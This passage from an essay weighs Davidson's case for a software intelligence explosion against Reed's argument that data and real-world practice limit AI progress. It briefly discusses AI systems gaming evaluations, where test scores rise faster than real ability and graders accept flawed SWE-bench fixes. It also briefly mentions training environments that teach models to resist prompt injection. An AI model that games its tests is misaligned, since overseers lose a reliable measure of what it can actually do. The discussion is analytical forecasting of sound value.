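Davidson also identifies an obstacle that might stop a software intelligence explosion altogether. Some improvements to training work well only when companies also increase the computing power and data used to train each model, and computing power by definition grows slowly during such an explosion. If software progress would be half as fast without that growth, it might not accelerate at all. Davidson reasonably treats this as a limit on computing power instead of data, so his answer on data does not settle whether an explosion would happen.

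### Do learning algorithms transfer?

In Davidson's third phase, AI learns the rest of the economy's jobs. Training for AI research will not have taught it most of these jobs, so he has to assume that the AI researchers will have found a learning algorithm that needs little data. He calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

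One objection is that the algorithm would have been developed on digital tasks and might not transfer to others. Davidson answers that trained networks transfer badly but learning algorithms transfer well. One of his examples is AlphaZero, whose chess network could not play Go, although the same algorithm learned both games.

AlphaZero shows that one algorithm can learn Go, chess and shogi, but chess and shogi share the features that made self-play work in Go. DeepMind later adapted it to formal proofs and to the search for faster algorithms. This widened its range, but only to tasks that also had an exact test of success.

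AlphaZero also needed a huge amount of practice in every game, whereas Davidson's argument depends on an algorithm that learns from very little. If each task in a job takes a week, 300 years of recordings would contain about 16,000 attempts. AlphaGo Zero played about 300 times as many games in its three-day run. AlphaZero's example gives no reason to think that an algorithm that learns from little data in one field will need equally little in another.

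His second example, the Transformer, covers a much wider range. Researchers developed it for language, and it also works for images, sound and robot control, but they still needed large collections of images, recordings or robot movements to train it. So although the Transformer is good evidence that a network design can be general, it is poor evidence that generality reduces the need for data. People also remember the Transformer because it transferred, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

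Davidson's best example is people. He observes that evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet it also works for reading, abstract mathematics and every modern job. People also learn from little data. According to Transformer, a teenager can learn to drive with around 20 hours of practice. Human learning shows that efficient, general learning is possible, but it is a single case, and evolution produced it through life in the real world instead of on digital tasks. People also designed modern jobs, and the teaching that prepares people for them, to suit human learners.

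Davidson replies that AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, because they could aim for transfer and measure it. They could develop an algorithm on coding and math, then test whether it also learns computer games, accounting software and outdated government IT systems, along with a few real-world tasks. DiscoRL gives this plan some support, because its learning rules also worked on games outside their training set. But all of its tests used simulated tasks with a score, so they don't show whether the rules would also work on real-world tasks, which is the last and largest step.

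### Reed's argument

Tom Reed (2026) had made nearly the opposite case four months earlier in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that automating AI research will not quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything. He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practice, and that most tasks can be practiced only through slow and expensive contact with the real world.

Reed begins with the records people leave when they work. Programmers produce code, and a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares training a model on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He adds that greater sample efficiency would not help with these tasks, because the necessary data doesn't exist.

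The comparison with AlphaZero partly undermines Reed's point. AlphaZero had no records of human games either, but it did not need them because it could learn by playing against itself. A missing record is a serious problem only if the learner also has nowhere to attempt the task or no way to tell whether it succeeded. The rest of Reed's essay, which is stronger, argues that this is usually the case.

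Automated AI researchers working inside a data center would have to judge each new system by its test scores. Reed reports that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If AIs improved themselves against such tests for a year, their scores might rise much faster than their real ability. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. The cars in Tartu that swerved around a simulated red light are a small example of this problem.

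Reed also argues, more tentatively, that some data cannot exist until an AI acts in the world. Nobody knows exactly what customers will buy until they have the chance to buy it, so he suspects that even a perfectly intelligent simulator could not produce the right training data for running a company. He gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks planning a strategy that becomes useless soon after he sits down with real opponents.

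Practice in simulation can still be worthwhile, because a prediction can be useful without being exact. Companies, for example, already learn something about new products from past sales. DORA practiced Diplomacy without people and was mediocre but not helpless in games with them. Its results are a good guide to how much worse a system is likely to do when it practices without people.

Reed considers the reply that automated researchers only need to invent an algorithm that learns quickly once it is deployed outside the data center. He doubts that they could tell good algorithms from bad ones without testing them on varied real problems. Davidson's plan for testing transfer directly addresses this doubt, so the two disagree about whether digital tasks are varied enough for such tests.

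Davidson and Reed disagree less about AI research itself. Davidson points out that AI companies have unlimited access to the setting where this research happens, because they do it themselves. Reed accepts that coding is an exception to his argument, since a company like Anthropic is its own customer. But he told Transformer that AI research also includes skills such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects, and that much of the knowledge is only in people's heads. He expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing the new approaches that Davidson's scenario requires.

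### What AI companies' spending suggests

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it odd to expect very capable AI soon while being enthusiastic about training models on tasks with checkable outcomes. He argues that this kind of training would have no future if companies were close to building something that learns as people do. In a passage that Reed quotes, Patel takes the companies' efforts to build in one skill after another as a hint that they expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

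The spending is also consistent with Davidson's scenario, because a company might use today's inefficient methods to train an AI researcher and then rely on it to discover a better learning algorithm. Patel's observation is therefore better evidence about the present, on which the two sides largely agree, than about what an automated researcher could find.

Patel suspects that AI will need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. He is more optimistic about the longer term. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted a big jump in the value of AI once models can keep learning on the job. He thinks this could look like an intelligence explosion even if AI research alone does not cause one, because AIs throughout the economy would be learning from their work. Like Reed, he expects the data to come from deployment.

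People who build training environments report that human expertise is still hard to replace. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. McIntyre told Transformer that designing these tasks takes experts in attacking AI systems, and that the number of top people to hire is limited. He warned that companies that go too fast will "just produce slop", though he said this could eventually change.

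Reed describes a similar process at another supplier, Mechanize, which says an engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one observed failure. At that rate, 200 engineers could build 10,000 environments in about a year. If each engineer cost $500,000, the total would be $100 million, while Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and he is probably right about this kind of work. A shortage of experts who can design the hardest tasks would be harder to solve with money. McIntyre knows that shortage first-hand, but he also runs a business that sells scarce expertise.

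### What would change each side's mind

Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. Davidson and Reed also agree that current training generalizes poorly and that data may delay the automation of AI research. Their remaining disagreements are mostly about things that researchers could measure:

| Question | Evidence for Davidson | Evidence for Reed |
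|---|---|---|
| Can one algorithm learn very different jobs from little data? | An algorithm developed on code and math learns an unrelated job with about as much practice as a person needs | Every new field still needs its own large collection of data or environments |
| Can companies judge progress from the inside? | Internal test scores keep predicting how useful systems are to outsiders | Scores rise while results outside barely change |
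| Can AI build good training environments? | Models trained in AI-built environments do as well on outside tests as those trained in expert-built ones | Experts have to spend as much time on each environment as before, or more |
| Does the slowdown stay constant? | Improvements keep coming faster after AI passes the best human researchers | Each improvement loses more time to missing data than the last |

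The question about learning new jobs is probably the most important, because an algorithm that could learn almost anything from a few weeks of recordings would greatly weaken most of Reed's objections. In a fair test, researchers would have to finalize the algorithm before anyone chose the job. Otherwise they might unknowingly adapt it to the job, and the result would show only that people can tailor an algorithm to a known task.

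Companies could start comparing internal scores with outside results now. Reed's SWE-bench figure shows that the two can differ widely at a given time, but his argument holds only if the gap persists or grows as systems improve. If maintainers came to accept nearly all the solutions that pass the tests, his best example would become evidence against his argument.

The hardest question to answer in advance is how much a lack of data would slow successive improvements. Nobody can measure this until AI systems have surpassed the best human researchers and then made several more improvements.
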